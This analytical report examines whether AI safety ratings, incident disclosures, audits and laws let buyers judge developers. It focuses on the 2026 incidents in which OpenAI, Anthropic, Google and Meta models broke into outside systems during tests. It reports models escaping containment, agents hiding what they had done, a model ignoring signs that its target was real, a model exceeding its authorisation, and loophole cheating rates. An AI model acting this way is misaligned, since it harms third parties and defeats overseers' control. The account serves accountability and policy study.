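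But persistence is only one part of a good response. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.7 rarely did. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They were concerned that the chatbots that gave up soonest tended to present themselves as the user's support, because suicide-prevention training teaches people to connect the person with help from others. The most persistent chatbots mostly repeated their advice. Only 2 per cent of all the replies that urged users to seek help asked what was stopping them.

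Models from the same company also differed widely. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never gave up, while its Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did. The researchers tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version gave up sooner in every pair. In OpenAI's two pairs, persistence fell by about half. The default model for free ChatGPT users never lasted through all ten refusals, so a rating of OpenAI's best models would not have described what those users get.

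The results may not apply exactly to the apps that people use, because Nepal and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and safety features that an app may add. Their simulated user also always refused in the same words. But the test measured behaviour directly, which neither company rating does for most of its indicators.

A public tracker from Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for safety, compares products on a wider range of behaviour. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one of the tracker's 17 tests measures how often a model cheats by using a loophole instead of completing its task. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

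Google did much better in a test of resistance to attackers who hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against its Gemini 4 Argon, the best result of any model, and 94.3 per cent of the time against the worst, an Nvidia model that anyone can download. Cheating and hidden instructions can both hurt the buyer directly, so a company choosing a model has a strong reason to look at these results.

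Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. But it developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Buyers should know about both connections, though neither shows that the results are wrong.

### Tests that developers ran on each other

Rivals have the expertise to test each other's models and a reason to look hard for faults. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. A developer has little reason to praise a competitor falsely, so Anthropic's praise for o3 and o4-mini is more credible than the same claim would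 be from OpenAI.

OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Its own models answered more questions but made more mistakes. A doctor might prefer no answer to a wrong one, while someone looking for ideas might prefer the opposite, so even an accurate comparison may not show that one model is better for everyone. The results were also out of date by the time they appeared, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.

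### Rating a company or a product

A company rating is too general for a hospital that wants a chatbot for patients. The hospital needs to know how a specific version behaves with the hospital's own instructions and safety features, and it needs a new test whenever the developer replaces that version. Anthropic's overall score changed by 0.01 between the last two editions of the Safety Index, although the company released several new models in that time.

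But tests of a finished product can't show how a developer treats employees who raise concerns, or what it does with a model before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time. An accident in that period could harm people who had never used the product, and even a perfect test result at launch would not reveal that risk. A buyer who cares about such dangers therefore needs a rating of the company.

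A useful label could therefore have two parts, one for the developer and one for the version on sale. It would also have to list results for each risk separately. If it averaged a good result for hidden instructions with a bad one for cheating, the average would not help a company worried about data theft or one worried about faulty code.

### Whether buyers use the ratings

There is little sign that buyers use the ratings much. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) said that the grades do not certify how safely a model works in practice. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) suggested that companies use the transparency index to prepare questions for suppliers. A law firm, for instance, could ask how a developer stores the contracts the firm uploads. Neither article mentions a customer that chose a developer because of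 its score.

Purchases do not follow the ratings closely either. Grok's share of US mobile use grew rapidly in 2025, although xAI tied for last place in that year's transparency index and got a D in the Safety Index. Anthropic's growth among businesses matches its first place in the Safety Index, but Kahn found that those customers mainly wanted performance. Researchers could use card records like those Egan and colleagues studied to see whether payments shifted after the Safety Index came out in July 2026, though any effect might be hard to separate from that of new models released at about the same time.

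Governments and developers have responded more visibly. According to Wan and colleagues, the first transparency index influenced the European Union's disclosure rules for general-purpose AI and a bill in the US Congress. For the second index, in 2024, companies published new information on about 17 of the 100 items on average. A rating can change what developers disclose even if few customers read it, but participation halved in 2025, which suggests that developers may not keep cooperating.

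A rating that appears once or twice a year can also be out of date when a buyer needs it. In October 2026, Exame was still reporting transparency scores for models that were the developers' flagships in May 2025. The Safety Index published in July 2026 used evidence only up to 3 June, so it did not cover OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face's systems that July.

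## The 2026 hacking incidents and what safety reports had told customers

Even a more up-to-date Safety Index would have missed most of the year's hacking incidents. By the index's cut-off date of 3 June 2026, models from Anthropic and Google had already entered outside organisations' systems without permission, but Anthropic did not discover its own models' intrusions until July and August. Until then, customers could have read an honest safety report from Anthropic and learned nothing about them.

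### What happened

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on it. During tests of hacking ability in July, OpenAI models escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. A research model that OpenAI kept for internal use did most of this. The research firms METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 700 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) worked together and often tried to hide what they had done, according to Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

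A month earlier, OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read internal files, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) explains. OpenAI found no sign that the model had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor".

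Anthropic has disclosed four cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of them, which happened during hacking exercises in test environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup error left the connection open, and Claude treated real organisations as part of the exercise. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave few details about it but did not think it was more severe than the others.

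Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests in May. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, Google is at least the fourth major developer to acknowledge such a case in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dashes in the table mark dates missing from The Insider and Mint.

| Developer and target | Event | Developer knew | Victim told | Public told | Who told the public |
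|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google, three companies | May | – | – | By late September | Google acknowledged it |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
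| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, a German-language wiki and other sites | – | – | – | Early September | The news agency Reuters |
| Meta, outside systems | – | – | – | By late September | Meta acknowledged it |

OpenAI took eight days to notice the Hugging Face attack and about eight weeks to find the Medicare intrusion. Anthropic didn't notice its January case for about seven months. OpenAI found its older cases by reviewing its past activity after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found its own in a search it began two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Neither company had caught these cases through routine monitoring. The disclosures came close together because the companies searched at about the same time, although the dated incidents were spread from January to July.

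OpenAI told Hugging Face the day after it noticed the suspicious activity, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had noticed nothing, and OpenAI took four weeks to tell it. Emails tabled in parliament and cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

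Anthropic was quicker, telling two of its three victims within three days of finding the incidents, although neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it went public. How quickly a developer warns an unsuspecting victim is one of the few signs of care that buyers can see afterwards. But these are only a handful of cases, and OpenAI's decision not to disclose the wiki incident until Reuters reported it suggests there may be others that are still not public. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, said he suspected that several top AI companies had incidents they hadn't disclosed, according to ARY News' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026).

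### What a buyer could have known

Buyers could have known that the models were good at hacking. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was treating the model as highly capable at hacking, as a precaution. O'Neill and Ghaffary recall in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a couple of months later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered so powerful and potentially dangerous that it strictly limited the release.

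Buyers could not know whether the developers' test environments could contain such models. A system card mainly describes the version that customers will use, with its safeguards switched on. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in these incidents were in training or testing, usually without the normal safeguards, and some were never meant for sale.

A card can also be out of date when it is published. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, a month after an early version had hacked outside systems, but did not learn of the hacking until August. The people who left ChatGPT for Claude at the end of February therefore could not have known that they were choosing a developer that had just had a serious containment failure.

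Safety frameworks had a similar gap. When OpenAI announced its 2025 framework, it said that models with "high" capability needed sufficient safeguards before release, and that models with "critical" capability also needed them during development. It didn't classify any model as critical until GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The frameworks that Google DeepMind and Meta published in February 2025 dealt mainly with theft of a model and misuse by outsiders. The table compares some of the developers' statements with what came out later.

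| Claim | Who could check it | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: highly capable models get sufficient safeguards before release | Too vague, since OpenAI decides what is sufficient | Internal models with reduced safeguards attacked Hugging Face |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: it may adopt some recommended safeguards if others do | Too vague | Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests |
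| Meta, 2025: its top risk level covers models that enable a catastrophe nobody could cause without them | Too vague | Meta acknowledged that a model of its own had entered real systems |
| Anthropic, February 2026: it plans to keep and analyse records of all its critical development work | Insiders only | It said in July that it could have done more to review network logs and test transcripts |
| Anthropic, July 2026: it found three incidents in 141,006 test runs | Insiders only | The review had missed a set of test runs, which led to a fourth incident |
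| OpenAI, 10 September 2026: no evidence that its model accessed credentials at the Medicare portal | Services Australia, from its own records | OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved |

Ordinary customers could not check any of these claims. Services Australia could compare OpenAI's account with its own records, and it confirmed the weakness in its portal within five days of the email. But the government still depended heavily on OpenAI. Marles first said that the agents' contact with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal". Days later, OpenAI reported that its agents had queried a health reporting system with an access key they had found exposed, and had tried and failed to get past controls at another site.

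Anthropic's figure of 141,006 test runs was precise but misleading, because the company had overlooked some runs. The mistake that caused the incidents was also honest. "Neither we nor our evaluation partner were aware" of the open connection, Anthropic said, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). If Anthropic had told customers in June that its hacking tests were sealed off from the internet, it would have believed this, so a penalty for false claims would probably have done little to prevent the error.

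Customers also can't check OpenAI's later claims. The company promised better conduct and described new safeguards in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and related statements. According to IT-Online's extracts, it claimed that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff. An insider could test this by replaying the June activity through the new system, but a customer can't. OpenAI also said it would resume the affected training of its most capable models once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. That condition is too vague to check, since only OpenAI knows how confident it is.

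According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. Anthropic may well be right, but its July review had also seemed complete, and Australian agencies would struggle to confirm the claim from their own records, since they had failed to notice OpenAI's model.

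Some statements deserve more trust because they embarrass the company that makes them. In July Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup, rather than Claude's own tendencies, for its first three incidents, describing them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*. By September it had identified two recurring faults in Claude itself: explaining away evidence that a target was real, and taking potentially harmful actions to finish a task. It also tested two newer models in a simulated version of one incident, and reported that they took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still "at concerning rates". The models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real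 system.

### How much a reassuring report is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a buyer should learn from a safety report. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones, and a buyer can't tell which is which. If 95 per cent of the careful ones and 80 per cent of the careless ones publish a reassuring report, there are 95 + 80 = 175 such reports. A developer with a reassuring report then has a 95 ÷ 175 = 54 per cent chance of being careful, only slightly above the 50 per cent chance before the buyer saw the report.

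If 90 of 100 careful developers and 30 of 100 careless ones pass an outside check, 90 of the 120 that pass are careful. Passing therefore raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50 to 75 per cent.

| What the buyer learns | Share of careful developers | Share of careless developers | Chance that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| It published a reassuring report | 95% | 80% | 54% |
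| It published no reassuring report | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| It passed the check | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| It failed the check | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |

If outside reviewers had to confirm a report's main claims, and this cut the share of careless developers with a reassuring report from 80 to 40 per cent, such a report would raise the chance that a developer is careful from 50 to 70 per cent. Even without outside checks, a missing report lowers that chance from 50 to 20 per cent in this example.

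Five reports in a row from one developer would raise the chance to about 70 per cent if each were independent evidence. The actual increase is smaller because the same people usually write the reports with the same methods, and a monitoring fault that hides one incident can hide the next.

Disclosed incidents are also hard to interpret. Suppose 60 per cent of careless developers have an incident in a given year, but only a quarter of those find and disclose it. Suppose only 20 per cent of careful developers have one, but three-quarters of those find and disclose it. In each group, 15 per cent of developers would disclose an incident, so buyers could not use a disclosure to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If careful developers searched even more thoroughly, buyers who avoided companies with disclosed incidents would tend to avoid the careful ones, which would give developers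 a reason to stop searching.

### Whether a safer choice remained

After four developers acknowledged similar incidents, a buyer could easily conclude that there was no safer choice.

But similar bad news about two developers does not have to erase a difference that buyers already saw between them. Suppose buyers think one developer has an 80 per cent chance of being careful and the other 50 per cent. Suppose also that 20 per cent of careful developers and 60 per cent of careless ones have an incident, and that every incident becomes public. If both developers have one, their chances of being careful fall to 57 and 25 per cent, but the gap between them grows slightly, from 30 to 32 percentage points. The gap would close if buyers had preferred the first developer only because they thought it would never have such an incident.

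The incidents also differed in ways that could matter to a buyer. OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet, while Anthropic left Claude connected by mistake. OpenAI's models may have been more prone to breaking out, or Claude may just not have needed to. Anthropic's error was more basic, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed it for months. Claude Opus 4.7 continued one attack after concluding that it was probably in a real system, whereas a newer Claude test model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic thought it needed more tests before drawing firm conclusions from this difference.

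METR had only part of OpenAI's data for its 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. For Anthropic's own incidents, the company promised METR broad access, according to Mint, including to transcripts from other periods and to employees, who could share confidential information. If Anthropic keeps that promise, this access is a better reason to prefer it than the number of incidents.

These differences gave most customers little self-interested reason to leave. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had not affected its customers' data, products or services. The victims were Hugging Face and a government agency, so w, the buyer's share of the harm, was close to zero for almost everyone paying for ChatGPT.

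### What customers did

According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), accountability requires that people can obtain information, discuss it with whoever is responsible, and impose a sanction. Customers can impose a sanction by leaving, but others got most of the information and discussion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release complete records so that independent researchers could investigate (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). Australia asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to attend its parliamentary inquiry. OpenAI offered its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead, and he apologised there in October.

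Kun compares AI with Wi-Fi equipment. Makers have their products tested for compatibility because nobody will buy a hotspot that fails to connect to some devices. A buyer would discover that fault within minutes, but a ChatGPT subscriber would have noticed nothing unusual on 18 June. Kun thinks that neither market pressure nor the law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

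OpenAI's reported revenue shows no sign that customers left in large numbers. The Business Times reported on 13 August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. The two reports imply growth of about 75 per cent in less than seven weeks, which is so fast that they may have measured different things, or the August figure may already have been old.

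Even accurate revenue figures would be a poor test of how customers responded to the incidents. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and a popular new model can bring in more money than a scandal costs. A company with a one-year contract may be unhappy in July and still be paying the following spring. The public also learned of the Medicare intrusion only five days before Axios published its figure. And revenue can't show how much faster OpenAI would have grown without the incidents.

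Comparing Australia with New Zealand would be a better test. The Medicare intrusion was major national news in Australia and probably received less attention in New Zealand, where people use the same products. Researchers with card payment records could compare ChatGPT cancellations in the two countries before and after 24 September. If cancellations rose in Australia but not in New Zealand, the intrusion would be the most likely reason. Researchers could also check whether those customers moved to another developer or stopped paying for AI.

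Employees reacted more visibly than customers. Two days before Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, O'Neill and Ghaffary reported. They know more than customers about how developers work, and they can object without giving up a product they use.

Governments may do more than either group. Information Age reported that the Medicare case had strengthened the Australian government's argument for AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI offered Australia a task force, technical help and credits from a fund for cyber defence. These could be useful, but bodies that accept the credits may find it harder to leave OpenAI if they come to rely on its products.

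### The model OpenAI held back

At the end of September, shortly before publishing its plan for Australia, OpenAI said it was holding back a version of Astra that had failed its safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. The version was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The Medicare model had shown the same kind of fault.

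OpenAI's decision to shelve its newest model is stronger evidence that it cares about safety than a reassuring report would be, because shelving a finished model means giving up sales and possibly losing customers to a rival. OpenAI also had to admit that the model had failed. But it had just been criticized worldwide over Medicare, and another incident would have been especially damaging, so even a developer that cared little about safety might have waited.

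Customers could not judge for themselves OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. They had no access to the model and did not know how often it had exceeded its limits or whether a rival would have released it. They also could not compare OpenAI with developers that had cancelled a model without announcing it, or that had trained more cautiously and so had no need to cancel one. A customer who rewarded OpenAI for its decision might have overlooked a more careful company that received no press coverage.

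A developer can also keep using a model internally after deciding not to sell it, and the models that reached Hugging Face and Medicare had been running internally. OpenAI had separately paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models. That addressed the danger from internal use more directly, but outsiders could not observe this pause either.

Gray Swan measured a low cheating rate for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is encouraging, but a model that avoids loopholes can still enter a system it has no permission to use. To find out whether OpenAI had fixed the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, someone outside the company would need to give both versions the test that the earlier one failed.

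## Inspections, audits and penalties for false safety claims

Outside checks of hidden quality are routine in other industries. Health inspectors visit restaurant kitchens that diners never see, and auditors measure emissions from factory chimneys. Economists have studied both and found that much depends on how a government sets up the check.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had long inspected restaurants, but diners had no easy way to compare the results until 1998, when the county introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Before the cards, inspectors could not punish a restaurant that scored above 60, and only about a quarter of restaurants were clean enough to have earned an A.

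*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores then rose by about 5 per cent. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by nearly 6 per cent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent. The move of diners to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so kitchens had apparently improved too.

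*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) disputes that grading caused the fall in illness. The researchers collected more data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California in the years before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. Because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, Ho and colleagues thought even a sound statistical method could miss a substantial effect in these data. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California, but they found no significant difference from the rest of the south. The end of the regional outbreak is a simpler explanation, although grading may also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties,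 for instance through chains.

The findings on scores and revenue do not depend on the hospital data. But inspectors assign the scores, and the Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that they became more lenient over time, so part of the 5 per cent may reflect this leniency. It also mentions grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Judging AI audits by their results will be even harder, because the catastrophes they should prevent are much rarer than food poisoning.

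### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

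The researchers and the regulator chose about half the plants at random and assigned auditors to them by lottery. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers returned to some of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other plants hired auditors as before.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but 59 per cent actually did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

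The old audits told the regulator almost nothing. Of every 100 plants, 41 were within the particulate limit, but auditors passed 93. Even if they passed all 41 clean plants, a plant that passed had only a 41 ÷ 93 = 44 per cent chance of being clean, barely above the 41 per cent for plants in general. If the new system cut the 52 false passes by 80 per cent, to about 10, a pass would mean an 80 per cent chance. (This is a rough illustration, because the 80 per cent reduction covers several pollutants.)

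Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution but lacked a reason to report it accurately under the old system. The trial can't show which change mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of them together. It also relied on a regulator that could punish plants over the pollution limit. Accurate reports might have changed little if only the plants' customers had read them, since most customers lived elsewhere.

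The two cases suggest how to judge any AI audit. If the developer picks the auditor, it can pick a lenient one, and if it also pays, the auditor has a reason to stay lenient. Buyers can use the results only if they are public and every developer faces the same test, as every restaurant in Los Angeles did. Auditors must also be penalized for false reports, so somebody has to repeat part of the work to catch them.

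### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor once a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

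The details below come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers its internal use of its models. The models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were in internal use at the time.

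The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent crude bribes, but an auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again next year. The temptation may be stronger than it was in Gujarat, where there were hundreds of plants to audit. An auditor that specialises in advanced AI might have only six possible clients, and could lose a sixth of its business if one left.

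The auditor has better access. It can see all the documents it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of those the developer publishes, although the developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and take no copies. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days.

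Buyers will struggle to compare these reports. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which largely means following its own framework. A developer with a strict framework may therefore fail an audit that one with a loose framework can pass easily. The audit could still expose a developer that ignores its own rules, which customers could not discover on their own.

The engrossed text sets developer fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It sets no fine for an auditor who signs a false report, and nobody has to repeat the auditor's work. An auditor could still face a fraud claim under other laws, but only if someone discovered that the report was false.

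Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. OpenAI took four weeks in the Medicare case, but that intrusion probably would not have counted, because most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might have counted, because the definition also includes models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. Even then, customers might have learned nothing, because the reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

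### Auditors without audits in California

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

Under SB 813, a state agency must publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may charge the developer they assess a market-rate fee that does not depend on the result, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law. The agency must develop procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its findings or has a conflict of interest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the state's criteria is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to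 Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits that state law requires. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register, so an auditor that files a false report could lose its business. But the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that lawmakers weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, while the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

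A careful developer may still volunteer for an audit, but this helps it only if buyers notice which developers have refused. Large customers could solve this by requiring audits in their contracts. MLex (2026) regards the two laws as a first step towards compulsory audits, which California has considered before. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft, apparently of the state's 2025 safety law, SB 53, would have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

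### Penalties for false claims

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Late amendments exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

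A $1 million fine is about 13 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. Suppose a false claim would bring in $20 million in profit and had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. The expected fine would be $100,000. To make the lie unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, or $40 million if audits raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent. Bad publicity could easily cost a developer with business customers more than the fine.

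Another difficulty is that people can disagree about what a developer's safety framework requires. In February 2026, in the first public accusation under SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model so good at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that developers adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. California's attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

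Developers could protect themselves by writing vaguer frameworks or saying less. A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, objected that the ban gives AI companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. The law limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and a report on each new model. It can't force an executive to speak frankly in an interview, although the good-faith exemption should protect one who does.

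New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules. DLA Piper (2026) sees the three states' laws as an emerging national standard for disclosure. Illinois and New York bar private lawsuits under their laws, so a customer who relied on a false safety claim must either hope that the state attorney general takes up the case or sue under another law.

These bans would miss many claims that customers care about. For example, OpenAI said it had no evidence of its model accessing credentials at the Medicare portal, but that statement concerned a minor intrusion, not a catastrophe. General consumer law is broader. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a letter in which a group of state attorneys general said that OpenAI's actions may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws.

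The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can also act against deceptive claims of any kind. On 30 September 2026 one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It is unclear whether the investigation covers safety claims. Axios said it was about AI safety, but that could mean what the models did rather than what the companies told customers. Under its general powers, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against further deception and seek fines if the company breaks it.

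### Europe's rules and the White House accord

The European Union goes further than the American states. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

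A signature is a poor guide for buyers. Mistral signed the whole code and xAI signed the safety chapter, yet both failed the Future of Life Institute's latest Safety Index, while Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show that it complies in some other way.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, that is up to $1.2 billion. Experts the Commission appoints have no need to please the developer, but under the code developers normally choose the outside evaluators who test their models before release. Developers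 send their detailed safety reports to the Commission, so buyers see little of them.

| Rule | Who picks and pays the auditor | What buyers can see | Largest fine for a developer | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A summary and a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No compulsory audit | The framework and a report on each new model | $1 million | Since January 2026 |
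| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Which auditors the state has approved or registered | None, but auditors can lose their status | Criteria by 2028, register by 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | The framework and a report on each new model | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | The Commission for its own tests, the developer for others | Little | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | Commission powers since August 2026 |

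The White House has only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. NDTV Profit quoted Trump calling it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord might still have some indirect legal force, because the FTC has long treated a company's broken privacy promises as deception and could take the same view of a developer that advertises an outside audit and never has one. The same reasoning could apply to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised that month.

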